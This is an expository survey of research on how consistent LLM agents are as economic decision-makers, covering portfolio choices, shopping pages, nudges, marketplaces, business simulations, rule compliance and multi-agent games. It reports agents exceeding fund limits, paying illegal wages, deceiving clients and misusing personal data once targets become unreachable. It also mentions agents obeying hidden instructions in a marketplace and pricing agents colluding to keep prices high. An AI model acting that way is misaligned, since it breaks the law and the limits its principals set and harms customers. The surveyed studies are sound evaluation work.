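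| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

Cycles were rare in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose choices formed a cycle in one in seven of the sets of three portfolios that could reveal one. (This figure is based on the transitivity score of 0.857 in the paper's table, but the text gives the lowest score as 0.957.) Some of those cycles may be noise, because Buchanan and Foster could only estimate Haiku's preferences by sampling its answers, 25 times per comparison, and chance can reverse the result when two portfolios are nearly tied. But they sampled Sonnet and OpenAI's models equally often and found no cycles.

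All twelve models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, a model chooses the riskier one if its $\beta$ is below about 0.0076. By these estimates, Qwen 3 8B would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. A saver who switched from one model to the other would therefore end up with different investments, even though her own preferences had not changed.

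### What the independence score measures

Independence of irrelevant alternatives was the weakest result, and at first sight it looks like strong evidence against capable models. Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, scored 0.122, while the old Llama with 8 billion scored 0.920. But an indecisive model scores well almost by default, and the definition of the score shows why. If adding a bad third portfolio changes the difference in value between the first two by $d$ points of return, the score is

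$$\frac{2}{1+e^{k|d|}}.$$

If the third portfolio shifted the comparison by 2 points in both models, Llama would score 0.96, almost the best possible result, because its $k$ is tiny. Gemma would score 0.10, which is almost the worst.

Solving the formula for $d$, which Buchanan and Foster don't do, gives a rough estimate because it starts from each model's average score. By this estimate, the third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's comparison by about 1.8 points of return and Llama's by about 4.2, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

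A principal cares about how much a disturbance changes the model's choices, as well as how large it is. Suppose portfolio A is worth 5 points more than B by the model's own standards. Gemma picks A more than 99 per cent of the time, even after a shift of 1.8 points against A. Llama picks A about 55 per cent of the time before a shift of 4.2 points and 51 per cent after it. Llama's odds hardly move because its choice was nearly random to begin with. If A is worth only 1 point more than B, the same 1.8-point shift takes Gemma from picking A about 81 per cent of the time to about 23. A disturbance can therefore reverse a decisive model's choice when the options are close in value and little is lost by a mistake, whereas a vague model often picks a much worse option with or without the disturbance.

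So Gemma's low score mostly reflects the scale of its logits. But greater decisiveness did make copies of Llama easier to disturb. When Buchanan and Foster trained them to have a $k$ of 1, 2 and 4, the estimated shift grew from about 0.10 to 0.14 and then 0.28 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, however, is nearly as decisive as Gemma 4 and scored 0.802, which implies a shift of only about 0.4 points.

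The researchers' test of position bias also lets us compare three pairs of open models without relying on the scale. The last two columns below show how often each model picked the same position in both orders, with the smaller model first in each entry.

| Models | Independence score | Estimated shift (points) | Position decides a real trade-off | Position decides a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.920, 0.763 | 4.2, 3.0 | 14%, 15% | 38%, 59% |
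| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.644, 0.322 | 2.4, 2.6 | 20%, 16% | 53%, 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.327, 0.122 | 6.5, 1.8 | 18%, 4% | 27%, 36% |

On the independence score, the larger model looks worse in every pair. On real trade-offs, where the choice matters, it is much better in the Gemma pair, slightly better in the Qwen pair and no better in the Llama pair. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o has a lower score than GPT-4o mini and a larger estimated shift (about 4.5 points against 1.8). Sonnet's shift is also larger than Haiku's, although their scores are almost equal. The estimates for these four commercial models are less reliable because the researchers had to infer the odds from repeated answers, and sampling noise by itself lowers the score.

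This supports the claim that greater capability doesn't remove all inconsistency. None of the open models chose a portfolio because of its position when another was better in every way. When the choice depended only on preference, some larger models were more consistent than smaller models in the same family, but others weren't.

### Rewording the question

An agent meets the same decision in many forms, so a useful preference has to stay the same when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster repeated the portfolio test with the same numbers, once in a compact layout ("A: expected return = 5%") and once in slightly different sentences, then re-estimated each open model's risk aversion.

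| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse of the twelve models only under the original wording. Under the other two wordings it is about as cautious as Gemma 4, so the almost fourfold range between models is partly due to the question's wording. Removing a few words changes Llama 3.1 8B from very cautious to nearly indifferent to risk, so a principal who relied on a single measurement of its attitude would be badly misled.

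The largest Gemma and the largest Llama are both steadier here than the smaller models in their families, and Gemma 4 is the steadiest, despite its very poor independence score. But Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model is steadier than its 14-billion-parameter one, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. With only seven models and three wordings, this is weak evidence that ability helps.

When Buchanan and Foster let four small models write out their reasoning before choosing, the bias towards options in one position grew in all four. Part of this growth comes from the models becoming more decisive. Dividing the bias by $k$ removes this effect and expresses the bias in points of return.

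| Model | Position bias, answering at once | Position bias, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |

Qwen's bias also switched from the first position to the second. The researchers suspect that the written reasoning may justify a choice that position has already influenced. The ability to write out reasoning seems to create an inconsistency here, but the models are small, and prompting an ordinary model to explain itself differs from training it to reason. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options hardly affected the commercial reasoning models they tested. Those models were given the odds and had a calculation to do, though, whereas the right choice between a portfolio with more return and one with less risk depends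 on a risk preference that the model must supply.

### Telling an error from a preference

All of these tests use choices to measure preferences, but a choice can also be a mistake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to estimate preferences and mistakes together. In their experiments, three open models of similar size (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played games in which an agent's own earnings can conflict with a partner's earnings and with an environmental outcome.

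In the public goods game, for example, each player gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the agent's contribution from the previous round. An agent that contributes 10 tokens loses 5 now and gains 8 in the next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead will contribute in every round except the last, while one that considers only the current round will never contribute. Someone who saw only the early rounds might mistake the agent that plans ahead for an altruist.

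The utility function in the model gives a weight to each motive. If $X$ is the agent's money, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the environmental outcome, then up to a fixed scale

$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E.$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the share of the money motive that goes to the partner, so 0 means pure selfishness and 0.5 means equal concern for self and partner. The sizes of the other three weights add up to 1.

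Abels and colleagues then allow for five ways of falling short. The agent may discount later rounds, ignore them altogether on some moves, choose imprecisely between actions of similar value, repeat its last action out of habit, or act at random. If $p_{\text{far}}$ and $p_{\text{near}}$ are the choice probabilities with and without planning ahead, and $n$ is the number of possible actions, the chance of action $a$ is

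$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{far}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{near}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{n}.$$

The model plans only one step ahead with probability $\omega$ and acts at random with probability $\epsilon$. Discounting, imprecision and habit affect the two probabilities in the brackets. The study searched for the combinations of weights and errors that made the observed moves most likely. It used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the choices varied.

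The prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, so a model could work out the consequences of its moves. Allowing for errors, rather than assuming perfect planning, improved predictions of moves in scenarios that the researchers had held back. Weights and errors estimated in one game also helped predict moves in the others. To that extent, the models had something like stable preferences across games.

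The models' preferences in the games didn't match those they showed in fifteen tests that Abels and colleagues also gave them. The tests, ten established and five designed by the researchers, ask for one-off choices such as how to divide money or how much to give up for the climate. In the tests, all three models weighted their own money and the other person's roughly equally, and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, the weight on the partner's money fell to nearly zero, and the weight on the environment was much lower. When the researchers used the test results to predict the final round of each game, where planning ahead makes no difference, the models earned more for themselves than predicted in every case.

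This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to audit an agent with a questionnaire, and better planning wouldn't obviously fix it. But the games and the one-off tests differ in ways that could justify different choices. A model might see less reason to be generous to a partner whose moves follow a script than to a person. The environmental outcome in the games is a number in the prompt, while some of the one-off tests involve real causes, such as retiring permits to emit carbon dioxide. A person could give money to the real cause and ignore the number without contradicting herself.

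Explicit instructions narrowed the gap. The researchers wrote 24 descriptions of what an agent should value, and the estimated weights broadly followed them, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tests. But an agent told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.98 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in one about sharing a resource that could run out. How closely an agent follows clear instructions may therefore still depend on the situation.

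The three models are about the same size, so the experiment can't show whether greater ability makes preferences steadier. Applying its method to a family of models from weak to strong could. If the error rate fell with ability while the weights stayed the same, stronger models would be pursuing the same aims more competently. If the weights varied more between games in stronger models, ability would be adding inconsistency.

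### Whether consistency costs ability

None of these experiments shows a developer sacrificing ability for consistency. Showing that would require making a model more consistent and finding that it then did worse at tasks with right answers. The closest evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o towards chosen preferences, and its accuracy on short factual questions stayed about the same. The rational-investor sentence slightly shifted answers about beliefs and preferences in the same direction.

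Large models that reason well about beliefs but choose like people aren't evidence of such a trade-off either. In Bini and colleagues' working paper, not yet peer-reviewed when it appeared in January 2026, the same models became better at reasoning about beliefs and worse at making choices as companies developed them. A training decision unrelated to their skill at probability could explain this.

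Buchanan and Foster had to trade off consistency against decisiveness when they trained Llama. The model would pick a portfolio that was 1 point better about 73 per cent of the time with $k$ at 1, and about 98 per cent of the time with $k$ at 4. A saver making one large investment may prefer the more decisive version and check close decisions by asking the agent again with the options in a different order.

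## Whether consistency in tests lasts in shops, markets and long tasks

A saver can test an agent's consistency by showing it the same two portfolios twice, in different orders, and comparing the answers. But a shopping agent usually sees a page once, in an order the shop chose, with badges and sales claims around each product. It may also have to bargain with a seller or manage a budget for months. A good score on single choices helps a principal only if it predicts what the agent does under these conditions.

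### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences a shopping agent's choices. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one type of product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers gave the agent a screenshot and told it to use its best judgement and buy something that would suit a typical person. Across nearly 4,000 pages per model, they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted the logit formula to the choices.

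| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the product in the best position | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
| Chance of choosing the product in the worst position | 3% (bottom row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| 10% chance becomes, with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% chance becomes, with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
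| 10% chance becomes, with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The first two rows are calculated from the fitted weights for eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would choose each product 12.5 per cent of the time. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini, it offset a 17 per cent increase. The doubling is probably an extrapolation beyond the prices the researchers tested, since they kept their price changes modest.

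GPT-4.1 favoured products in the first column, Claude those in the middle two and Gemini those in the last two. A preference for the top of the page could be defended because real shops often put popular products there, but that reasoning should lead all three models to favour the same positions. Their preferences look more like habits than judgements about how shops arrange products.

The biases were also hard to remove. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, although telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to it. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so the cause isn't how the models read images. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to its official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so anyone who had measured the preview's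 bias would have had to measure it again.

Allouah and colleagues also tested choices that should be easy, in which one listing was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating than otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper item about 9 per cent of the time. With a discount of only 1 per cent, the older GPT-4o failed to choose it more than 25 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63 per cent. When one item's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o chose a different item in 71.7 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Larger differences led to far fewer mistakes.

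Buchanan and Foster also tested GPT-4o. In their single-token test, it always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Choosing correctly between two portfolios described in a line of text evidently didn't guarantee that it would find the best of eight products on a page. The number of options, the format and the size of the difference all changed between the two tests, so we can't tell which of them caused the errors. Missing a 1 per cent discount on a 20-dollar stapler also costs only 20 cents. Still, a principal who had seen the first result would have been too confident about how GPT-4o would do in the second test.

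Sellers can take advantage of these habits. The researchers had another language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

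### Hypersensitive to nudges, or immune to them

A *nudge* steers a choice by changing how the options appear, without removing any of them. Researchers seem to disagree completely about whether nudges work on AI agents.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which several baskets hold hidden numbers of prizes, and each kind of prize is worth a different number of points. The player can pay to uncover individual numbers before picking a basket. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51 per cent of the time when it was not offered as the default and 88 per cent of the time when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and the small reasoning model o3-mini took the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the human rate.

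Taking the default was a good idea, though, because the game always offered the basket with the most prizes and accepting it saved the cost of looking. GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 163 points to 180, close to the 184 that perfect play would earn, while people's rose from 161 to 175. In another nudge, the game suggested a basket picked at random and revealed the prize it held most of. The models usually followed this poorer advice too, accepting it between 62 and 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. GPT-4o averaged 171 points in ordinary rounds but less than 159 in rounds with the suggestion, while people did about equally well in both.

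The same three researchers and three colleagues then tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on a replica of a shopping website (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*). Each agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in the cart. Some pages had an extra sentence under the product's name. Thirty people made the same choices. The extra sentences changed people's probability of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for a lower price, 5 for a higher rating and 4 for the order of viewing. For some agents, these effects reached more than 90 points.

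Jafar Sabbah and Oguz Acar reported almost the opposite in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026, after running thousands of simulated shopping rounds with four leading models. According to La Nación's *Economía del comportamiento*, scarcity claims, countdowns, crossed-out prices and coupons had no consistent effect on the agents, and sometimes made them less likely to buy. Only higher star ratings made them more likely to buy a product, while higher prices made them less likely to.

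Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as a nudge. Of the ten sentences that Cherep, Ma and colleagues used, one gave a time limit of an hour and another called the product a limited edition. The others included "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", free shipping, and a warning that the buyer couldn't return the product. A sensible shopper should respond to all three, because they change what she gets for her money. A large average effect across the ten sentences is therefore weak evidence about countdowns. Allouah and colleagues agree with Sabbah and Acar about scarcity. An "Only X Remaining" label had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini less likely to choose the product.

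The way researchers measure an effect matters as much. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed agents two equally priced products with matching ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of choices the product wins when it costs a fraction $g$ more than the other, the value of the sentence is

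$$\text{PE}=\inf\{g: S(g)\le \tfrac12\},$$

the smallest price premium at which the product loses its advantage. They put the sentence on each product and in each position equally often, so that position wouldn't distort the average. The results below are premiums for headphones, in per cent of the price.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
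| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95 per cent of the time. But on a 130-dollar pair of headphones, the scarcity claim was worth only about 2 dollars, slightly less than a neutral factual sentence. A test at equal prices alone would have overstated the model's sensitivity to scarcity, because almost any difference can decide a choice between tied products. Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product only 19 per cent of the time at equal prices, so the same claim attracted one model and put off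 another.

This makes the age of the models a weaker explanation for the clash than it first seems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it already gave up almost nothing for scarcity. It gave up more for popularity and expertise, which aren't on Sabbah and Acar's list as La Nación gives it. Those claims can be informative, and GPT-4o partly treated them that way. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth almost nothing on a coffee machine, while a claim about more suitable experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

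The result in the last row of the table is harder to justify, because both sentences state the same return rate. GPT-4o would still pay about 29 dollars more for the headphones whose seller mentioned the buyers who kept them, while Llama would pay nothing extra. These premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. When one of two identical products cost 10 per cent more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini chose it 35 per cent of the time, so the smaller model's premiums partly reflect its low price sensitivity. The researchers tested only one scarcity sentence, on six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, so another wording might have a stronger effect.

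An agent's indifference to sales tactics isn't always desirable. Ignoring a crossed-out price is sensible if the final price is the same, but a valid coupon lowers the final price, and an agent that ignores one may miss the discount for its principal.

### Taking the first offer

Unlike a shop page, which shows all the options at once, a market presents offers one after another, so an agent has to decide when to stop looking. Microsoft Research's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulates this with agents that buy from other agents. La Nación reports that between 80 and 100 per cent of the buying agents accepted the first proposal they received. Some also fell for fake reviews and hidden instructions.

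Suppose suppliers' offers for a part are spread evenly between 80 and 120 dollars. An agent that takes the first offer pays 100 dollars on average. The cheapest of three offers averages 90 dollars, and the cheapest of a hundred about 80.40. Taking the first offer therefore costs the principal an average of 10 dollars when there are three sellers and nearly 20 when there are a hundred. It also rewards the seller who answers fastest and gives that seller little reason to offer a better price.

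Almost every model did worse in the Magentic Marketplace when it got 100 search results instead of 3. Perhaps the agents found it harder to decide which sellers to approach. Taking the first offer can't explain the drop by itself, because the first of a hundred offers is no worse on average than the first of three. Whatever the cause, a test that puts two options in one prompt wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because an agent can rank the offers it compares consistently and still compare very few.

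A team at Kyoto University simulated price negotiations and found that AI buyers got worse deals when the seller opened with a high price. This happened with every model they tested, though the effect was somewhat weaker in reasoning models. A buyer might learn something from a high opening price about what the seller will accept, so a small effect needn't be irrational, but a seller who knows about it can exploit it by asking for more.

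### Running a business for months

Small mistakes can add up over a long task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents 500 simulated dollars and a vending machine to run. An agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee, none of which is difficult on any one day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, ended with about 2,200 dollars on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent would forget an order or misread a delivery date and draw the wrong conclusion, and it rarely recovered.

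Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested Claude in a real shop. In Project Vend, which began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025, they asked it to stock a small shop and make a profit. Within about a month the business went from $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold some goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which newer Claude models mostly stopped running at a loss. But the company had also given the agent better records of what it had paid, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from better models and how much from better procedures. A firm that wants a dependable agent might not need to know, but buying the newer model without adopting the procedures could be risky.

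Anyone can run the simulated vending machine many times, with the same demand and a different model each time, which makes it possible to tell bad luck from bad judgement. But the simulation has no customers who invent sob stories to get a discount, as employees did in Project Vend. Project Vend covered only a few shops, even after Anthropic extended it to its New York and London offices. The employees also knew they were dealing with an experiment, and Anthropic, which ran it, makes Claude. The same is true of Project Deal, where Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings. When a company reports that its own product lost money, the report is fairly believable because the company has little reason to invent a loss, but somebody else needs to confirm any improvement it reports.

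### Breaking rules to meet a target

Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good agent, because breaking the law can be profitable. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) point out in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* that long simulations such as *Vending-Bench* test whether an agent stays coherent, not whether it follows the rules. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, tests whether agents follow the rules in 828 cases where they manage a fund, quote prices in a financial market, advise clients and lend to them, set wages, or set prices for a delivery platform.

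The cases cover four kinds of violation. The agent can break a numerical rule, such as a minimum wage or a limit on how much of a fund goes into one asset. It can deceive people, for example by leaving a fee out of an advertisement. It can also discriminate, or use personal data without permission. The agent acts through software tools, so in most cases a program checks the number the agent entered. Claude Opus 4.6 judges violations that lie in the wording. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 89 per cent of the time on a sample, and it tended to miss violations expressed in euphemisms.

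Ling and colleagues also varied the source of the pressure. In some cases the agent had only a performance target. In others, the user asked it to break the rule, or the request was legitimate but someone else, such as a manager or client, pushed for a violation. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke a rule, first by kind of violation and then by source of pressure.

| Model | Numerical rule | Deception | Discrimination | Privacy | Target only | User asks | Someone else pushes |
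|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 1.0 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.3 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 32.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 | 34.0 | 13.8 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| o3-mini | 28.7 | 28.1 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 21.9 | 18.0 | 30.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 |
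| GLM-5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 | 22.9 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 29.5 | 43.1 | 48.1 |

Overall, the violation rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for GLM-5 to 40.6 per cent for the small Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.4 at 10.7 per cent. These rates exclude cases where the agent did nothing, so inaction doesn't count as compliance, but the rates also don't show how often it happened. When a user asked GLM-5 for a wage below the legal minimum, it took no action 71 per cent of the time. When it did act, it broke the law 57 per cent of the time.

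Most of the models committed more violations when a user directly asked for one than when they only had a target to meet. The limit on a fund's largest holding was an exception. All eight models refused every request for a trade above the limit, but with only a return target to meet, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it in 92 per cent of its actions and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 per cent. A test that only asked these two models to break the limit would have found no violations.

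The label "target only" is not quite accurate, however. In one wage-setting case of this kind, nobody asks the agent to break the law, but the prompt includes a draft pay scale with a starting wage below the legal minimum and a warning from a vice president that higher pay could freeze some of the vacancies. In the run that Ling and colleagues print, Qwen2.5-7B corrected the illegal wage. The results in this column therefore don't show that agents think of violations entirely by themselves.

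### When the target moves out of reach

The single cases didn't test what an agent does after weeks in the job. Ling and colleagues therefore ran some of the tasks for 30 periods, with a memory that carried over from one period to the next. The target rose after period 10 and again after period 20, except in a matched set of runs where it stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of actions that broke the rule in the single cases on the fund limit, where the agent had only a target, and in the long runs.

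| Model | Fund, single cases | Fund, periods 1–10 | Fund, periods 11–20 | Fund, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 100 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 90 | 76.7 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
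| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

Single cases poorly predicted how models would behave in long runs. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 seemed almost perfectly safe in single cases but ended up exceeding the limit in every action in the long runs. GPT-5.4-mini did very badly in single cases but kept to the limit for the first ten periods of the long runs. In the delivery-pricing task, DeepSeek-V3.2 broke a legal price ceiling 81 per cent of the time in single cases with only a target, but hardly any model broke it in the long runs, whether or not the target rose.

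In the fund and wage tasks, agents with a fixed target completed all 30 periods without a violation, so time alone didn't lead them to break rules. Behaviour changed when no legal action could meet the target. From period 11, no trade within the limit could reach the fund's target, and from period 21, the wage target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Agents then had to either miss the target or break the rule. Models that followed one rule didn't always follow the other. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 all kept paying the legal wage, but two of them abandoned the fund limit almost at once.

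Unlike the gradual confusion of the vending machine agents, this failure can be produced deliberately by setting a target that is impossible to meet legally, which makes it easier to deal with in one way. It would be a mistake to wait for warning signs, because most of the agents went from no violations to nearly all violations in a single step. Somebody watching the fund in period 10 would have seen nothing wrong. A broker's software could have stopped these trades by rejecting any order above the limit, much as a bank can enforce a spending cap. Software that notices a fee missing from an advertisement is much harder to write.

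## What happens when many payoff-maximising agents meet

When every agent does the best thing for its own principal, all the principals can end up worse off than if the agents had been less single-minded. Economists call this a *social dilemma*. Software that rejects trades over a fund's limit may not prevent it, because it can happen without any agent breaking a rule or making a mistake.

### Four players and a shared pot

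In the usual example, a version of the public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing.

| Other players who give | Result of giving | Result of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

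A player who gives 100 points adds 200 to the pot but gets 50 of that back, so keeping the points leaves the player 50 better off in every row. An agent that maximises its principal's points will therefore keep them, whatever it expects from the others. If all four principals use such an agent, each ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would have had if all had given.

These agents are consistent and easy to predict, and they do what a self-interested principal wants. If she switched to a more generous agent, she would lose 50 points and only the other three would benefit, so principals face the same dilemma when they choose their agents.

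### Reasoning models give less

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 on this game. Each pair had one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from the same company. They ran the game 100 times with each model and told it that future interaction was uncertain.

| Pair | Gave without reasoning | Gave with reasoning |
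|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. But when the researchers made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, it gave only 33 per cent of the time, so reasoning seems to matter by itself. They suggest that the habit of keeping may come from poker programs, which are built for games where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that working through the payoffs shows that keeping always pays 50 more.

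Reasoning doesn't fully determine whether a model gives, though. Claude nearly always gave even with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave without any. The prompt also didn't tell the models to maximise their points, so the percentages describe default preferences. Li and Shirado acknowledge that models can become more cooperative when someone specifies their preferences.

They then had groups of four play ten rounds, with every mix of GPT-4o and o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o gave. GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. These figures appear to be how much more the whole group earned than it would have if nobody gave, because four players who kept everything would have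 4,000 points after ten rounds. If so, each principal ended with about 1,983 points in the all-GPT-4o groups and 1,185 in the all-o1 groups.

Even a selfish agent can find giving worthwhile if it expects to play again. The researchers didn't tell the models in advance that there would be more rounds, so no model could plan for them in the first one.

### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Competing sellers have a similar dilemma, but when they escape it, their customers pay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They used the same simulated market in which Lu and colleagues later tested their fine-tuned agents, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The demand formula gives these profits per round:

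| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.70, seller 2 charges 1.93 | 41 | 22 |

Undercutting raises a seller's profit for one round, but the rival can respond by lowering its own prices. If both sellers stay at 1.93, together they make about 23 more per round than at the competitive price, while customers lose about 39 in consumer surplus. Cooperation between the sellers therefore makes buyers and sellers as a whole worse off, whereas cooperation in the public goods game makes the group better off.

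Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was software, and they could communicate only through their prices. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it wrote in the previous round. The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each of two prompts.

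One prompt told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above 1.93, and profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first prompt also knew that lower prices sell more, because they said so when asked, so the wording apparently changed what they paid attention to.

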